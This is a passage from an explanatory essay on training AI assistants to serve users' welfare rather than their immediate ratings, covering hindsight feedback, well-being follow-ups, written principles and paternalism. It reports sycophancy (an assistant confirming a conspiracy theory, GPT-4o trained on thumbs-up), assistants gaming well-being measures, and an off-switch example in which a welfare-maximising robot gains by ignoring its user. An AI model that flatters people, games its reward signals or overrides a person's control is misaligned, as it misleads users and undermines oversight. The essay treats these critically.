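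The experiment demonstrates well what is wrong with immediate ratings, but shopping is an easy case. The researchers chose the requirements, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. To give hindsight feedback on advice about a quarrel with a friend, a developer would have to wait for the friend's reaction or simulate it. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to mislead people, because what the assistant tells the user does not affect the simulated facts. But training on a simulation in which apologies nearly always work could still lead an assistant to recommend apologising to people the user would do better to avoid.

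People can revise their first impression of a response after seeing its consequences, but their later judgment is still a preference and can also be mistaken. For example, the users who thanked Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory would probably still have given it a good rating a month later.

### Adding measures of well-being

Developers could also follow up with questions about people's lives instead of their opinion of the assistant. Suppose Yusuf asks about a quarrel with his brother, gets a candid answer and gives it a low rating. Suppose also that 40% of the people who benefit from such answers give them low ratings, compared with 60% of those who don't benefit. If the probability that the answer benefited Yusuf was 50% before he rated it, his low rating reduces it to 40%, because the likelihood ratio is 2/3.

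Four weeks later, Yusuf reports that he and his brother are getting on better. If 60% of people who benefited would report this and 20% of those who did not would, the report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying even odds by 2/3 and then by 3 gives odds of 2 to 1, so the probability that the answer benefited him is now 2/3. Training on the rating alone would have made such answers rarer, even though this one probably benefited him.

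This calculation assumes that the rating and the report are independent once we know whether the answer benefited him. They wouldn't be if, for example, cheerful people gave higher ratings and better reports whatever the assistant told them, and we would then be counting his cheerfulness twice as evidence that the answer benefited him.

The main difficulty is that one answer usually has a tiny effect on a person's life, and many other things happen to that person in four weeks. A developer would need about 6,300 people using each of two versions of an assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being. Large companies have enough users for this, but they couldn't repeat it for every pair of answers. Well-being measures are therefore more useful for choosing between versions of an assistant, or for learning which kinds of rating predict good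 outcomes, than for scoring individual answers.

Well-being measures can go wrong in the same way as ratings if developers train on them. An assistant might learn to make people report that they are happy, perhaps by telling them every evening how much progress they have made. Developers should keep some measures out of training to use as an independent check. OpenAI failed to do this when it both trained and tested GPT-4o on users' thumbs up. Follow-ups also require people to share private information about their health and relationships, and the people doing worst may be least likely to reply.

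### Written principles

A developer can instead write down what an assistant should not do to please people, such as reassure them with claims it has reason to think are false. If breaking this principle only lowers an answer's score by half a point, a flattering lie rated 2 ends up with 1.5 and still ranks above an honest answer rated 1. If the developer excludes such answers altogether, the lie won't be chosen however highly people rate it. The GPT-4o update is a reason to prefer firm limits for serious harms, because small changes in how signals are weighted can let users' approval outweigh the rest.

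In constitutional AI, one method of this kind, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such methods are a step in the right direction because they make the standards explicit. But in 2024 they doubted that language models could reliably make subtle moral judgments, though newer models may do better.

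Principles that are too general may miss harms that nobody had in mind, as "helpful, honest and harmless" may have done in Anthropic's test with disempowering answers. Precise rules can block good answers as well as bad ones. For example, a rule against taking sides in personal conflicts would reduce flattery, but it would also stop an assistant from telling a woman that her partner's violence is not her fault.

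A principle that protects the user's own interests passes the overruling test for the answers it forbids. But it doesn't help in choosing among the answers it allows, so if that choice is based on ratings, preferences are still the goal within the limits the principle sets.

### Who decides when to overrule a preference

A developer who overrules users' ratings to benefit them can be accused of paternalism, which usually means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. A critic could ask why a company should decide that Zofia needs candour when she wants to hear that she was right.

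The company can discount Zofia's ratings without refusing her anything. It can conclude that her five-star ratings are poor evidence that flattery benefits people, and stop training the assistant to flatter everyone by default. This interferes very little with her choices, because the company can still let the assistant comfort her when she asks.

An assistant trained on ratings alone would give nearly everyone the answer that most raters prefer, so this wouldn't leave the choice to users either. Raheja and Pochhi describe an extreme case, in which an assistant trained without a penalty ignores minority preferences altogether. Developers have to choose some default, and following the majority of raters is one option.

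The charge is stronger when a developer goes against a particular person's wishes because of its own view of what is good for her. The developer knows little about Zofia, may profit if she uses the product more, and will apply any mistaken idea it has about what is good for people to millions of them.

The robot in the off-switch example gained by waiting for Xenia's decision because she always knew whether the holiday would be good for her. If she made the wrong decision 40% of the time, letting her decide would be worth only 2 units, the same as booking without asking. If she were wrong more often, a robot designed only to promote her welfare would do better by ignoring her. A person's right to switch off a machine, or to refuse its advice, therefore shouldn't depend on the machine's estimate of how well that person judges their own good.

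Overruling a person's preference can be much less objectionable if she has consented to it, because the reason for overruling it can then come from her. Suppose Zofia tells an assistant in January that she wants honest criticism of her novel, then gives its honest criticism one star in March. If the assistant stays honest, it is doing what she asked. But her earlier wish isn't always the better guide, since she may have found that criticism keeps her from writing. She should be able to change her request, and a developer worried about decisions made in anger could delay the change until the next day.

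Many people never change their settings, so the developer's default still matters. Someone who has used a flattering assistant for a year may also choose flattery partly out of habit. The developer can offer her a week with the other setting before asking again which she prefers.

Zofia may still want flattery after trying both and learning what flattery does. Under the evidential account, we can still doubt that it is good for her, but respect for her own conception of her well-being is a reason to provide it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision rather than pretending to know which option is best. The assistant could tell Zofia that it is being supportive and not impartial, then do as she asks. If she wanted encouragement to stop taking her medicine, it could explain the risks and decline to call the idea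 good, but leave the decision to her.

Individual settings can't determine the defaults or the limits that apply to everyone. Gabriel argues that because reasonable people disagree about values, the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for AI, not to discover the true moral theory and build it in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to have a say, and suggest sometimes giving more weight to those most at risk from a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. For example, people who have been dependent on an AI companion could help write the rules for such products.

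Users need to be able to find out what the rules are and challenge them, whoever writes them. Suppose a developer makes its AI companion suggest a break after two hours of conversation because it thinks long sessions are bad for people. It should publish the rule and its reasons, and let some users try the companion without the rule. If those users are doing as well as the others months later, concern for users' welfare gives the developer little reason to keep it.
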